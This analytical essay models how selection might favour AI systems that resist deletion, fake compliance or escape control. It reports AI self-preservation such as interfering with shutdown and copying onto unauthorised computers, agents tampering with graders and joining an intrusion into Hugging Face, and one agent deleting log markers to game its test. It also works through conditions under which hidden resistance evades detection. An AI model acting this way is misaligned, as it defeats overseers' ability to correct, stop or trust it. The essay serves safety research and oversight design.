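Boudry is right about who controls selection, but the system does show people handing over the design of new variants, which in AI is much of a breeder's foresight. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* models a further step, in which agents generate variants of themselves, keep the best and decide how many to try. In this model, trying more variants always speeds up adaptation. But if the test measures the wrong thing, the agents reach the wrong behaviour faster while their scores keep improving. Natural selection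 acting on real results can eventually correct the error, though perhaps slowly.

Choosing the test therefore gives people control only over what the test measures. Neither SWE-bench nor Polyglot measures whether an agent lets people stop it. A modified agent that ignored a time limit and fixed more bugs as a result would get a higher score unless somebody checked for the violation.

If AI systems eventually ran the whole process, selection still might not be blind. Boudry and Friederich expect such systems to plan their own development, and question why a superintelligent AI would rely on clumsy trial and error. That makes sense for a single system. But if several rivals each planned carefully, those whose plans led to the most copies would still come to outnumber the others.

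### An AI that understands the test

Unlike a dog, an advanced AI might know what the people selecting it want. If it had selfish aims, it could behave well during selection to protect those aims, which AI safety researchers call deceptive alignment or scheming. This could weaken the comparison with domestication, because people would be selecting AIs for behavior that hides their aims.

Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish AI with this understanding would try to subvert its own domestication. But they reply that the objection is nearly circular, because Hendrycks needs to explain why AI would become selfish, and a story in which it hides its selfishness assumes that it is already selfish. They add that a Darwinian version would need deception to build up over many generations, each slightly more selfish than the last, without developers noticing and selecting against it. They know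 of no compelling reason to expect that.

Using deception to explain where selfishness came from is circular. That objection is weaker against the more modest claim that selection could preserve selfishness once it existed, because selection explains why a variant spreads, not why it first appears. The first selfish variant might come from imitating human writing or from the kind of reasoning Omohundro described.

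Whether hidden selfishness would then spread is a separate question. Suppose a developer tests a varied population before each round of copying. Cooperative variants and secretly selfish ones both pass 95% of the time, while openly selfish ones pass 10% of the time. All variants that pass leave the same number of copies.

| | Cooperative | Openly selfish | Selfish but hiding it |
|---|---|---|---|
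| At the start | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| After one round | 96.4% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| After two rounds | 98.5% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

Testing raises the share of selfish variants that hide their aims from one in twenty to more than four in five after two rounds. But the hidden ones stay at about 1% of the population, because hiding only makes them as successful as the cooperative variants. To take over, they need a further advantage, such as cutting corners that customers don't notice. If that brought them 5% more copies per round, they would reach half the population in about 90 rounds. This supports Boudry and Friederich's demand for a reason to expect gradual build-up, though a clean test result also becomes less and less informative about whatever selfishness remains.

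Heavier penalties do not necessarily help. In Lo and Zhao's model, selfish behaviour remains advantageous if penalties are too weak, but overly strong penalties can make faking compliance or evading control more advantageous than complying. They cite a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI in which roughly 1,200 AI agents spent much of their effort trying to understand, fool or tamper with the system that graded them. About 700 of the agents took part in an intrusion into Hugging Face's systems. This behaviour occurred within one evaluation, so it does not show selection over generations, but it suggests that agents can already direct their effort at the test itself.

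Müller and his co-authors said in April that language models already show deceptive competence. Boudry doubts this and attributes the apparent deception to models continuing a story as human writing would. He expects laboratories to retrain any model that behaves this way. Müller and his co-authors answer that deception, whatever its origin, gives AI leverage over people that could help it copy itself.

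In his response to them, Boudry argues that real deception requires a stake in the outcome. A moth with misleading wing patterns has no intentions, but its genes become more common if predators fall for the patterns. He says a deployed language model's propagation doesn't depend on how well it deceives anyone. This is hard to reconcile with his point about retraining. If laboratories change or drop models they catch deceiving people, a model that deceives people without getting caught is more likely to stay in use and become the basis for the next one. The feedback may be weak, but it is the same kind he describes in moths.

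### How near uncontrolled copying is

Everyone in the exchange agrees that uncontrolled copying would be dangerous. Boudry endorses a ban on releasing self-replicating agents into the wild, and in his earlier essay he expects that some AI will probably go feral eventually, through accident or malice. The institute's statement goes further and calls for people to keep "absolute and complete" central control of AI reproduction, since imperfect control favours whatever escapes it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. People already cannot keep that degree of control over models with published weights.

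The remaining dispute is about how soon this could happen and how bad it would be. In their April paper, Müller and colleagues asked whether a "Wuhan moment" was approaching, after the city where COVID-19 first appeared. Boudry called this overblown, because the coronavirus came from a lineage that had evolved in wild animals for hundreds of millions of years, while AI has always been under human control. Müller and colleagues replied that he had misread the comparison. They meant that people knew the possible routes to a new pandemic beforehand and could have restricted them. On timing, they point to experiments in which AI systems have already copied themselves, including onto computers the systems had no permission to use.

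Besides copying themselves, the systems in a feral population would have to vary and keep finding computers to run on while people tried to remove them. Variation may be the easier of the two. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* suggests that a language model could work out which functions it needs to survive and then find code that provides them, without waiting for a lucky mutation.

The authors appeal to the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to put off cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Boudry objects that precaution can also do harm. He blames it for deaths from fossil-fuel pollution that nuclear power would have prevented, though he accepts that a truly catastrophic and irreversible risk could justify an exception. A ban on releasing self-replicating agents would do little harm compared with giving up nuclear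 power, which may be why he supports one anyway.

Boudry bases his forecast of an arms race without a winner partly on the fact that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction. This is somewhat reassuring if feral AI depends on people to run power stations and build computers, but less so if AI competes with people for the same resources, as the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research expects, because competitors do not need each other to survive.

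### Measurable thresholds

Terms such as "breeder" and "ecosystem" don't tell a regulator when to act. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS that followed the exchange by a few days, propose that risk assessments also ask whether a system contains a working evolutionary loop. They list five properties to check. Applied to three systems already described, the check would come out roughly like this:

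| Property | GPT-4o | Darwin Gödel Machine | Tierra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creates new copies by itself | No, OpenAI does | Yes, within the experiment | Yes |
| Passes changes on | Only through OpenAI's training | Yes, in the agents' code | Yes, in the programs' code |
| Source of variation | OpenAI's training | A language model that rewrites code | Random errors |
| Selection pressure | User feedback and OpenAI's decisions | Coding tests that people chose | Competition for memory and processor time |
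| Access to the outside world | Limited | Coding tasks only | None |

Tierra had a complete loop but was harmless because its programs could not spread outside it. A company's coding agent might come closer to causing harm than any of the three if it kept notes between jobs, revised its own instructions and could rent servers. Rana and Singh mention Continual Harness, a project in which an agent refines its instructions, skills and memory while it works.

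They want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records covering instructions, memory, tools, merged models and the settings under which each version runs. Developers could release an agent only if it could not acquire cloud computing or deploy itself without supervision, ran in isolation from other systems, and passed shutdown tests, including in unfamiliar situations. Each variant would carry a signature that the developer could revoke.

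Most of these thresholds are yes-or-no rules, which makes them easier to enforce than a judgement about whether an AI is "feral". With lineage records, an auditor could also check whether slow responses to shutdown orders pass from one version to the next, which the Hugging Face family trees don't show. But the rules would bind only developers who follow them. Revoking a signature stops an agent only on computers that check signatures, and anyone who has downloaded the weights can run them on a computer that doesn't.

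## How strong the pressure is while people control copying

Rana and Singh's lineage records and shutdown tests would help people notice AI systems that resist removal. Whether resistance spreads depends heavily on how often people notice it and how often they remove systems. If removal is rare, a system gains little by resisting.

### Removal and detection

The following model is only an illustration, with invented numbers. In each generation, people remove an ordinary copy with probability d, perhaps because its job has ended or a cheaper product has come out. Copies of a resisting variant avoid a fraction r of these removals, so people remove them with probability d(1 − r). But people may also notice that a copy is resisting and withdraw it for that reason, with probability q per generation.

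An ordinary copy survives with probability 1 − d. A resister has to avoid both kinds of removal, so it survives with probability (1 − q)(1 − d + dr). If survivors of both variants leave the same number of new copies, resisting pays only if (1 − q)(1 − d + dr) is greater than 1 − d. Rearranged, the condition is:

q < dr / (1 − d + dr)

Suppose resistance works half the time, so r is 0.5. The last two columns give the time resisters would take to grow from 1% to half of the population, calculated with the odds formula.

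| Ordinary copies removed per generation (d) | Resisting pays if q is below | Generations to reach half, if q = 0 | Generations to reach half, if q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 453 | Never |
| 20% | 11% | 39 | 69 |
| 50% | 33% | 11 | 13 |

Resisting deletion is a greater advantage when more copies are deleted. If 2% are deleted each generation, resisting saves a copy only about once in a hundred generations, so a 1% risk of detection cancels the benefit. A firm that deletes half its agents every generation would have to catch a third of the resisters to stop them from spreading.

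The threshold for q is lower in a growing market. In the earlier formula for copies in use, people also make n new copies for each existing one. Adding n to the survival rates of both variants changes the condition to q < dr / (1 − d + dr + n). If people remove 20% of copies and make four new ones for each existing copy, the threshold falls from 11% to 2%, because withdrawing a resister also prevents the copies people would have made from it.

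The model oversimplifies how people catch resisters. A copy that resists only when somebody tries to delete it risks little, because the worst outcome is the deletion it already faced. Detection puts such a copy at a disadvantage only if people find it before a real deletion attempt, for example with a surprise shutdown test, or if they respond by withdrawing related copies too.

Withdrawing the siblings can be very effective. Suppose a variant has 1,000 copies, people try to remove 200 of them in a generation, and 100 get away. If people have only a 1% chance of noticing each escape, they have a 63% chance of noticing at least one. If they then withdraw the variant everywhere, resisting leaves it with fewer copies on average, because 63% is far above the 11% threshold. To stay under the threshold, the chance of noticing any single escape would have to be below about 1 in 850. Bacteria don't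 lose their siblings in this way when one is caught resisting. Withdrawal loses its advantage, though, if people can't tell which variant an escaped copy belongs to, or if thousands of users have downloaded the variant's weights.

Averages are also misleading when people withdraw every copy of a variant at once. If the chance of this is 10% per generation, just below the 11% threshold, the average number of copies grows slightly relative to ordinary variants. But any one variant facing that risk has only a 12% chance of lasting twenty generations.

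No good measurements of r or q exist for deployed systems. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) covers two studies of self-preservation and rates their evidence as consistent but weak. One study put 16 major models through staged crises in which a model could preserve its goal only by taking a harmful action. Neither study tested for subtler behaviour such as hiding capabilities or gathering resources. Studies like these measure how often models try to resist in an artificial emergency, but the threshold depends on how often resistance succeeds and how often people notice it in ordinary use.

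### Penalties that are too weak or too strong

In the model above, people never withdraw an innocent copy by mistake, and a resister can't avoid detection by giving something up. Lo and Zhao allow for both in the part of their November 2026 paper on human control.

Their model follows AI instances that earn resources, such as revenue, and use them to finance further instances. An aligned instance spends a fraction c of its resources on a service to people, such as public health. People evaluate the instances and reduce the number of copies that an instance leaves by a fraction π, the penalty, if they judge that it isn't helping. They misjudge an instance with probability ε. There are four types:

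- Self-directed instances spend everything on their own replication and suffer the penalty unless people misjudge them.
- Compliant instances pay the cost of helping, c, and sometimes suffer the penalty by mistake.
- Display instances are self-directed but pay a cost c_D to look aligned, so they never suffer the penalty.
- Escape instances pay a cost c_E to replicate outside the channels that people control.

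The next table gives each type's growth factor, the number of copies an instance leaves per generation. Growth factors are given as multiples of m, the number a self-directed instance would leave if there were no penalty. In Lo and Zhao's worked case, c and ε are 0.10, c_D is 0.15 and c_E is 0.20.

| Type | Growth factor | π = 0.1 | π = 0.3 | π = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-directed | m[1 − (1 − ε)π] | 0.910 | 0.730 | 0.190 |
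| Compliant | m(1 − c)(1 − επ) | 0.891 | 0.873 | 0.819 |
| Display | m(1 − c_D) | 0.850 | 0.850 | 0.850 |
| Escape | m(1 − c_E) | 0.800 | 0.800 | 0.800 |

Self-directed instances grow fastest under the weak penalty, compliant ones under the moderate penalty and display ones under the harsh penalty. Compliant instances outgrow openly self-directed ones only if the penalty is above c / (1 − 2ε + cε), about 0.123 here. They outgrow both display and escape instances only if the penalty is below (min(c_D, c_E) − c) / (ε(1 − c)), about 0.556 here.

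The penalty has an upper limit because people misjudge some compliant instances. A harsher penalty does more damage to those instances and none to the instances that give up some replication to look aligned. Under the same assumptions about how much each strategy slows replication, if people misjudged fewer than about 5.6% of instances, even a penalty that stopped all replication would favour compliance. If they misjudged more than about 27%, no penalty would. Once the penalty exceeds the lower limit, more accurate evaluation therefore does more good than harsher punishment. If looking aligned slows replication less than being aligned does, selection can never favour compliance, however accurate the evaluation.

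Even a penalty within the useful range is slow to remove instances that fake compliance. At a penalty of 0.3, compliant instances that start at 1% of the population would overtake openly self-directed ones in about 26 generations, but would need about 172 to overtake those that fake compliance. These figures rest on assumed fitness losses, and Lo and Zhao describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

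### How this applies to deletion

In this model, "self-directed" describes what an instance does with its resources, not whether it resists deletion. A trading program that spends all its profits on running more copies of itself is self-directed even if it stops when its owner tells it to. A hospital assistant that uses much of its computing time to help patients is aligned, yet it might resist a shutdown because patients still need it. The escape type is the closest to a system that resists deletion, since it replicates where people can't stop it.

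The comparison is still useful because accepting removal also reduces the number of copies that survive. In the removal model, an ordinary copy survives with probability 1 − d, and an undetected resister survives with probability 1 − d + dr. Accepting removal therefore loses a fraction dr / (1 − d + dr) of the copies that an undetected resister would keep, which is also the threshold for q. Lo and Zhao find that with perfect evaluation and no way to fake or escape, alignment wins whenever the penalty exceeds the disadvantage of being aligned. The removal model has the same rule, with detection as the penalty.

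Together, the two models give a reason to worry about heavy routine deletion. If resistance works half the time, accepting removal leaves 11% fewer copies than resisting when people remove a fifth of copies per generation, and 33% fewer when they remove half. Suppose hiding resistance reduces copies by 15%, the figure used for display in the worked case. Once people remove more than about 26% of ordinary copies per generation, hiding reduces copies by less than accepting removal does, and no penalty can make up the difference.

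People can respond by making resistance harder to hide. They can also reduce a variant's losses from removal without ending fewer instances. If a firm ends an agent after each job and starts another from the same variant for the next job, the variant loses nothing, so d should count only the agents that the firm doesn't replace with the same variant. Heavy turnover is much less dangerous when the replacements come from the variant that stopped willingly.

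Müller and colleagues, in their reply to Boudry, mention a trade-off between usefulness and controllability that makes the risk worse. In Lo and Zhao's terms, this trade-off is the cost of compliance. The cost of accepting shutdown may be small, since an agent that stops when told to can still finish most of its work. But an agent that checks with a person before every risky step could lose a lot of business to one that doesn't.

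### After control ends

Lo and Zhao use "decoupling" for the moment when people stop controlling which AI systems replicate. What happens next depends on which type has prevailed by then. If it is the display type, the population only looked aligned, and it stops looking aligned once there is no penalty to avoid. They compare this to a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to stop pretending. In their version, no AI has to plan anything or change its aims, because the self-directed instances were already in the majority.

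Genuine alignment erodes gradually. Suppose that after decoupling, people help all AI systems equally. Aligned instances still help people but get nothing extra for it. If helping lowers their copying rate by 5% in each AI generation, the ratio of fully aligned to self-directed instances falls to about 0.95^50, or 7.7%, of its starting value after 50 AI generations. An AI generation here is one cycle of training and deployment, and 50 of them fit in a human generation of 25 to 30 years if each takes six or seven months.

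That is a thirteenfold drop, but people might not notice it for decades. If fully aligned instances started as 99% of the population and self-directed ones as the other 1%, the aligned share would be 88% after one human generation, 37% after two and 4% after three. Change is similarly slow in Lo and Zhao's simulations, which ran 40 AI generations with a penalty and a reward for helping, and then removed both. With 50 AI generations per human generation, the average share of aligned behaviour stayed at 87% or more through the first human generation after control ended, although selection was pushing it towards 48%, 20% or 38%, depending on the case. The median run took between 12 and 45 human generations to get close to those levels. People who checked on AI systems twenty years after giving up control could easily conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

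A willingness to be shut down would decline in the same way if it lasted only because people penalised refusal. The speed would depend on how many fewer copies willing systems left than unwilling ones. If they left 0.5% fewer per generation, the ratio of willing to unwilling systems would fall by 22% over 50 generations.

### Restoring the systems that helped

In Lo and Zhao's model, restoring helpful systems first after a shared failure favours good behaviour, as penalties do. The copies in a lineage often share the same weights, data centres and suppliers, so one fault can stop all of them at once. Helping slightly reduces how much a lineage is copied in a normal generation, but being restored first can save the lineage after such a fault.

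In one simulation, a self-directed instance leaves two copies in a normal generation and a helpful one leaves 1.8. In a shared failure, people restore one copy of each helpful instance and no self-directed ones. If there is one failure in twenty generations, a lineage that never helps is wiped out. A lineage in which half the instances help at any time ends up about 40% larger than one in which all of them do, because it grows faster in the nineteen normal generations. With these numbers, half is the best share.

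If restoration is the only thing people offer, the share of helpful behaviour that maximises a lineage's long-run growth is:

p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)(h_A/h_H)/(2s − 1)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. Here p is the probability of a shared failure in a generation. The accuracy of targeting, s, is the probability that people restore a helpful instance, and they restore a self-directed instance with probability 1 − s. h_A/h_H is the ratio of how well the lineage can restore itself to how well people can restore it.

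According to the formula, the effect requires people to aim their help accurately, since self-directed instances that people restore get the insurance without helping. The lineage must also depend on people, since one that can recover alone doesn't need their help. Suppose failures occur in 2% of generations and helping lowers fitness by 10%. Even if people's accuracy is perfect and the lineage can't restore itself, selection favours helping only 20% of the time. It favours no helping if people's accuracy is below about 86%, or if the lineage can restore itself at least about a fifth as well as people can.

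Being helpful gives a lineage an advantage over its rivals only if people treat helpful systems better than others. If helpful AI makes people richer and they spend the money maintaining every AI system, the systems that contributed nothing benefit just as much.

Neither condition is secure. A lineage can put resources into its own means of recovery, and once these give more protection than the same resources used to help people, selection abruptly switches from favoring helpfulness to favoring self-reliance. If the AI population grows while the amount of human repair work stays fixed, each system may get too little repair to matter. Checking which systems deserve help also takes effort, and people who don't check benefit from the work of those who do.

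To see how demanding the conditions are, Lo and Zhao drew 400,000 combinations of parameters from ranges they chose. Selection favoured some helping in 7.9% of the combinations, and enough helping to sustain the human population in 2.4%. These percentages are not probabilities, since nobody knows the real ranges. They are low partly because helpful AI gets no reward between disasters in this version of the model. When people also gave a reward in normal times equal to 20% of an instance's output, the share of combinations with enough helping to sustain the human population rose from 2.4% to 36.4%.

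Rewards in normal times may well matter more than restoration. Customers already pay for useful AI every day, which is close to Cowen's point that people copy the systems that please them. In the model, selection favours helping all the time if (2s − 1) times the reward is at least the cost, where s is accuracy. With 90% accuracy and a cost of 10% of normal output, the reward must be at least 12.5% of normal output.

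The same approach could make AI systems easier to delete. After an outage, a company could first restart the agents that had always stopped when told to, and customers could favor those agents when renewing contracts. But the second condition is harder to satisfy here, because a system that can restart itself from a hidden copy doesn't depend on the company, so the incentive not to resist deletion is weaker.

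### The comparison with antibiotics

The comparison of imperfect control with antibiotics comes from Müller, Steels and Szathmáry's April paper. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they write that containment "is bound to undermine its own efficiency" unless it is 100% effective.

Research on bacteria supports the general idea but shows that removal has to reach a certain level before it favors resistance. Gullberg, Cao and colleagues (2011), in *Selection of Resistant Bacteria at Very Low Antibiotic Concentrations*, grew resistant and susceptible strains together for up to 80 generations and measured which gained ground. Without the drug, the resistant strains generally lost because resistance slowed their growth. As the dose rose, the benefit of resistance increased until it offset the slower growth. Below the dose where this happens, called the minimal selective concentration, resistance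 declines even though the drug is present.

The removal model has a similar threshold. If resistance works half the time and people detect 5% of resisters per generation, resistance becomes an advantage when they remove more than about 9.5% of ordinary copies. So imperfect control doesn't always select for evasion. But the bacterial threshold was only 1/4 to 1/230 of the dose that stops susceptible bacteria from growing, depending on the drug and the mutation. Gullberg and colleagues also grew twenty populations of susceptible *Salmonella* at a quarter of that dose of streptomycin. After 400 generations, every population contained some bacteria that could withstand more than eight times the dose that had stopped the original strain.

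The dose also affects which kind of resistance spreads. At high doses, even a mutation that slows growth severely can spread, because the drug kills the competing bacteria. At low doses, susceptible bacteria survive and grow more slowly, so only resistance that slows growth slightly can spread. For AI, light deletion would favour forms of resistance that people seldom notice or mind, like the office assistant's unreadable notes. An agent that openly refused orders would spread only under heavy deletion. Over time, bacteria often acquire further mutations that restore their growth without removing the resistance. AI variants that became better at resisting unnoticed would have the same advantage.

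A high drug dose affects resistance in two opposing ways, as *Does High-Dose Antimicrobial Chemotherapy Prevent the Evolution of Resistance?* (Day and Read, 2016) shows mathematically. It leaves fewer bacteria to produce resistant mutants, which supports the advice that *Aggressive Chemotherapy and the Selection of Drug Resistant Pathogens* quotes from the 1945 Nobel lecture of Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin: "if you use penicillin, use enough". But a high dose also clears away the competitors that had been holding back any existing mutants, which biologists call competitive release. This can give resistance a larger advantage, which is a reason to use smaller doses. In a malaria experiment that *Rapid Response to Selection, Competitive Release and Increased Transmission Potential* describes, resistant parasites reached their highest densities in the most heavily treated infections.

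Day and Read conclude that the risk of resistance is greatest at intermediate doses. A high enough dose stops even the resistant strain, but a patient may not tolerate it. The best choice is therefore either the highest tolerable dose or the lowest one that works, depending on the infection. A company that discovers a few resisting agents is in a similar position. If it can be sure of removing every copy, it should do so at once. If it shuts down most of its agents but misses the resisters, they get the work that the others were doing.

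The company has two options that a doctor usually lacks. It can refill the vacancies from a stored copy of the ordinary variant, so the resisters gain nothing from the loss of their competitors. It can also look for resistance and remove the systems that show it, whereas an antibiotic kills only the susceptible bacteria. Ofria took the second approach when he finally got control of his Avida programs by acting directly on the trait he wanted to prevent. The comparison with antibiotics is therefore much closer for AI that copies itself on other people's computers, where nobody can refill vacancies or inspect every copy.

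Boudry accepts the argument for AI of that kind. He writes that AI systems reproducing in the wild would probably be very hard to stamp out, and notes that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. But he expects an arms race in which obedient AIs would help hunt down the others. He thinks the danger would become existential only if a rogue AI improved itself so fast that it won before anyone could respond, which he finds very implausible.

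This reply is about how much damage evasive AI would do. He doesn't dispute that removal would make such AI more evasive, and if defenders keep up, continued selection for evasion is an arms race. His optimism also depends on the obedient AIs staying obedient as they become capable enough to catch the others. In a footnote, he mentions an exception to his rule that predators rarely wipe out their prey, the large animals that humans drove to extinction in the late Pleistocene. He answers that those animals had no intelligent defenders, while feral AIs would face competition from benign ones. This answer is fair if benign AIs have at least as much computing power as feral ones and are free to use it.

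### Few generations and deliberate redesign

Selection acts over generations, and AI models have had few. A developer that released a new model every three months would produce only sixteen generations in four years. If resistance worked half the time and people never detected it, resisters that started at 1% of the population would reach 1.2% after those sixteen generations if people removed 2% of ordinary copies per generation, 6% if they removed 20%, and 87% if they removed 50%.

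An AI system's instructions and memory change much faster than its weights. Suppose a firm starts new agents every day and copies the instructions and memory of the ones still running. Even in the weakest case in the removal model, resisters reached half the population in 453 generations, which would take about fifteen months at one generation a day. The selection pressure on instructions and memory could therefore be considerable while selection among the underlying models had barely begun.

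Bacteria reproduce much faster than developers release models. Without the drug, the *Salmonella* in Gullberg and colleagues' experiments could double about every 23 minutes. At that rate, 400 generations would take less than a week of uninterrupted growth, compared with a century for the developer that releases four models a year.

AI developers do not have to wait for selection, however, because they can redesign their systems. Lo and Zhao's companion paper, *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, compares three ways for a population to adjust when its environment changes. Each individual chooses one of two actions, and only those that chose the one that works leave offspring. One action used to work 40% of the time and now works 60% of the time. The lineage that grows fastest in the long run is one in which 60% of members choose that action. At the start, only one individual in 10,000 belongs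 to such a lineage.

- In Darwinian evolution, behaviour never changes within a lineage, so the population adjusts only as the better lineage outgrows the other.
- In Lamarckian evolution, the members of the other lineage also learn. They close 10% of the gap between their behaviour and the best one in each generation, and pass the improvement on.
- In agent-directed evolution, they also generate modified versions of themselves before learning, and keep the best. Each version closes a random part of the gap, up to half of it.

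The measure of success is how much growth the population loses by behaving less than optimally. In 200,000 simulated runs, reducing that loss to 1% of its initial level took an average of about 145 generations with Darwinian evolution, 22 with Lamarckian evolution and 6.2 with agent-directed evolution. At four generations a year, that is about 36, 5.5 and 1.5 years. In the agent-directed runs, agents tried one modified version per generation. Trying ten reduced the average to 3.9 generations.

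Much of the delay under natural selection comes from the better lineage starting out rare. By the odds formula, it needs about 114 generations to reach half the population. If no lineage had the better behaviour at the start, selection could never produce it in this model, which leaves out mutation, but learning still would.

Learning is faster than selection in the long run if it closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap each generation, where Δ is the better lineage's growth advantage. In the simulation, Δ was about 0.081, so learning had to close more than 7.8% of the gap each generation, and it closed 10%.

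Retraining can also stop resistance from spreading. In the earlier case, where people remove a fifth of ordinary copies, resistance works half the time and nobody detects it, resisters leave 1.125 copies for each one that ordinary variants leave. If the developer retrains every copy before the next release, and this turns some resisters into ordinary systems, resisters decline while they are rare as long as retraining corrects more than 11% of them per generation. The threshold is the same for detection, because the resistant variant loses a copy whether retraining corrects it or people withdraw it.

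If resisters start as half the population, they reach 76% after ten generations without retraining, but fall to 12% if retraining corrects 20% of them each generation. Selection favours resistance equally in both cases, but in the second, retraining outweighs it. Weaker retraining only limits the spread of resistance. If it corrects 10% of resisters per generation, they settle at about 10% of the population, and if it corrects 5%, they settle at about 55%.

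Laboratories can probably correct far more than 11% of the resistance they know about, since they retrain models on purpose and can test the result before release. This is the best reason to think selection for resisting deletion is weak while people control copying. It applies much less to entrenchment, because retraining a model doesn't stop the payroll system from depending on the model's notes.

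Redesign can also make agents more likely to resist being stopped. If agents modified themselves to score well on long tasks, and ignoring stop orders raised their scores, that behavior could spread through a lineage in a few generations.

Retraining also depends on the test that guides it. As the companion paper warns, agents can improve towards the wrong target, and selection could be slow to correct even a small error. Suppose a faulty test steers the learners in the simulation towards choosing the action 55% of the time instead of 60%. By the paper's formulas, the lineage with the right behaviour would then have an advantage of only about 0.5% per generation, and would need roughly 1,800 generations to grow from one in 10,000 to half the population.

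The Darwin Gödel Machine, which evolves coding agents, ran into a faulty test of this kind. According to *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, the system was supposed to reduce cases in which agents falsely reported using a tool, but one agent got a perfect score by removing the log markers that the evaluation used to detect these false reports. If a developer tested for resistance by reading an agent's own record of how it responded to stop orders, the variants with the best scores might be those that left out the entries that showed resistance.

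## Whether selection would produce a drive to survive for its own sake

Selection acts on what systems do, so a motive matters only when it changes behaviour in a way that affects copying. Suppose a firm copies the agents that are still running at the end of each month. One is still running because it fears deletion, another because it has work to finish, and a third because nobody knows how to shut it down. If all three leave the same number of copies, selection can't favour any of them.

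A terminal survival drive would therefore spread only if systems that value their own continuation for its own sake leave more copies than their rivals. Some rivals would protect themselves only while another goal requires it (instrumental self-preservation), and others would persist without any motive to survive.

### Persistence with no motive

Simple programs can evolve to prolong their own existence without any information about it, as Shkolnikov showed in *Artificial Id* (2026). In the experiment, a small controller steered a simulated body around a virtual Petri dish. Each controller had a limited lifetime, and its clock ran twenty times slower near food. When its time ran out, a mutated copy of a randomly chosen living controller took over the body. The controllers received no reward for finding food and no information about how long they had left. With only twenty adjustable numbers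 each, they were too simple to reason about either.

In one version, the controllers had to use a local sense of the food's direction. The starting population was near the food about 3% of the time, compared with 68% to 86% over the last twenty of 100 lifetimes. When Shkolnikov swapped the left and right food sensors, a population that could no longer evolve steered away from the food, while one that could still evolve adapted. In an easier version, selection produced a constant backward push that happened to keep the body near the food. A steering rule that Shkolnikov wrote by hand worked better, but the push evolved more easily.

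These controllers were too simple to have motives, so the result can't show that selection would leave a more capable system without a drive to survive. It does show that a system's long survival is poor evidence that it wants to survive. The backward push also suggests that the first kind of persistence to spread will be the one closest to what a system already does. An office assistant, for example, is more likely to persist because its awkward file format makes it hard to replace than because it fears deletion.

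### Situations that separate the motives

Suppose a charity uses an AI agent to raise money for a church roof. Switching it off halfway through its work would not show which drive it had, just as with the agent that was moving a company's records. The next table compares how agents would tend to behave in five other situations.

| Situation | No motive | Instrumental self-preservation | Terminal survival drive |
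|---|---|---|---|
| The charity has its roof | Carries on with its habits | Accepts shutdown | Resists |
| A better fundraiser is available | Carries on with its habits | Accepts, and may help with the handover | Resists |
| The shutdown is too quick for reasoning | Carries on with its habits | Does nothing, unless it prepared earlier | Resists by reflex |
| The charity moves it to a food bank appeal | Carries on with its habits | Protects itself only if the new appeal needs it | Resists shutdown as before |
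| Ending one instance would help the rest | Carries on with its habits | Accepts if the rest can raise the money | Resists if it values that instance |

Researchers cannot always test whether an agent values survival for its own sake by watching what it does after finishing its task, because many commercial goals never end. An agent told to raise as much money as possible always has a reason to keep going, so offering to replace it with a system better at raising money would reveal more about its motives than waiting for it to finish.

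An agent that wants the roof mended may resist being retrained to raise money for the food bank, since that won't mend the roof. An agent that valued only its own survival would not object if it regarded the retrained agent as itself. So a terminal drive to survive could make an agent easier to retrain and harder to switch off. If an agent protects itself only to achieve its goal, replacing that goal would also remove its old reason for protecting itself, whereas a terminal drive would remain.

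Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, tries to distinguish terminal from instrumental self-preservation by examining an agent's internal state instead of its behaviour. Altman hypothesises that a terminal drive ties the parts of that state together more closely, which should raise entanglement entropy, a statistic borrowed from quantum physics. The method classified every agent correctly in a simple grid world, but the objectives of those agents were known in advance, unlike those of a large language model.

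In staged tests, some language models have interfered with shutdown or tried to avoid replacement. Both studies covered in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* used acute threats, and an agent that valued survival for its own sake might react to these in the same way as one that valued it only as a means to other goals. Some models explained their actions by citing their value to the organisation rather than any interest of their own. The review concludes that this evidence isn't yet enough to distinguish instrumental self-preservation from simpler patterns that the scenario triggers.

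Testing whether a finished model resists deletion cannot show that selection produced the resistance, because the model could have learned it from imitating human writing or from ordinary training. Evidence of selection would require data from several releases on whether the variants that resisted left more copies than those that did not.

### When evolution builds in an intermediate aim

Economists have studied a similar question about people. If only descendants count in evolution, why do people want food and sex for their own sake? They could want only descendants and work out that they need food and sex to have them.

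Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain this with a simple model. An agent gets one offer, such as a chance to eat. It survives to reproduce with probability p if it accepts and q if it refuses. The agent receives only noisy signals of both probabilities, and it turns them into estimates by a single rule because evolution can't give it the right background knowledge for every situation. It values reproductive success at 1 and may also place a value, y, on accepting itself. It accepts if y + δ > 0, where δ is its estimate of p − q.

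If the agent's estimates are flawless, the best value of y is 0, so an agent that cares only about success does best. If they are flawed, some other value of y is nearly always better, because this built-in liking makes up for what the agent fails to understand. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that evolution need not make courtship pleasant for an agent that likes sex and knows what leads to it. The economist Arthur Robson similarly argued, in a talk listed in Tinbergen Institute's *CREED Seminars Amsterdam* (2014), that the best strength for a preference depends on how much the outcome matters and on how little the agent knows about that.

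In the case of survival, the model's "accept" means "stay switched on". Suppose an AI agent always underestimates by 10 percentage points how much staying on improves its chance of leaving copies. If staying on would add 6 points, the agent estimates a loss of 4 and lets people switch it off. A built-in preference for staying on, equivalent to 10 points, corrects the mistake. But the same preference would harm an agent with accurate estimates, because the agent would stay on even when doing so lowered its chance of leaving copies by 6 points.

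This suggests that selection would produce a weaker drive to survive for its own sake as AI systems got better at understanding their situation. Such a drive is most useful to an agent that cannot work out what it would lose by being removed, or cannot do so in time. An excellent planner would get most of the benefit without the drive, and would not try to survive when that would be a mistake.

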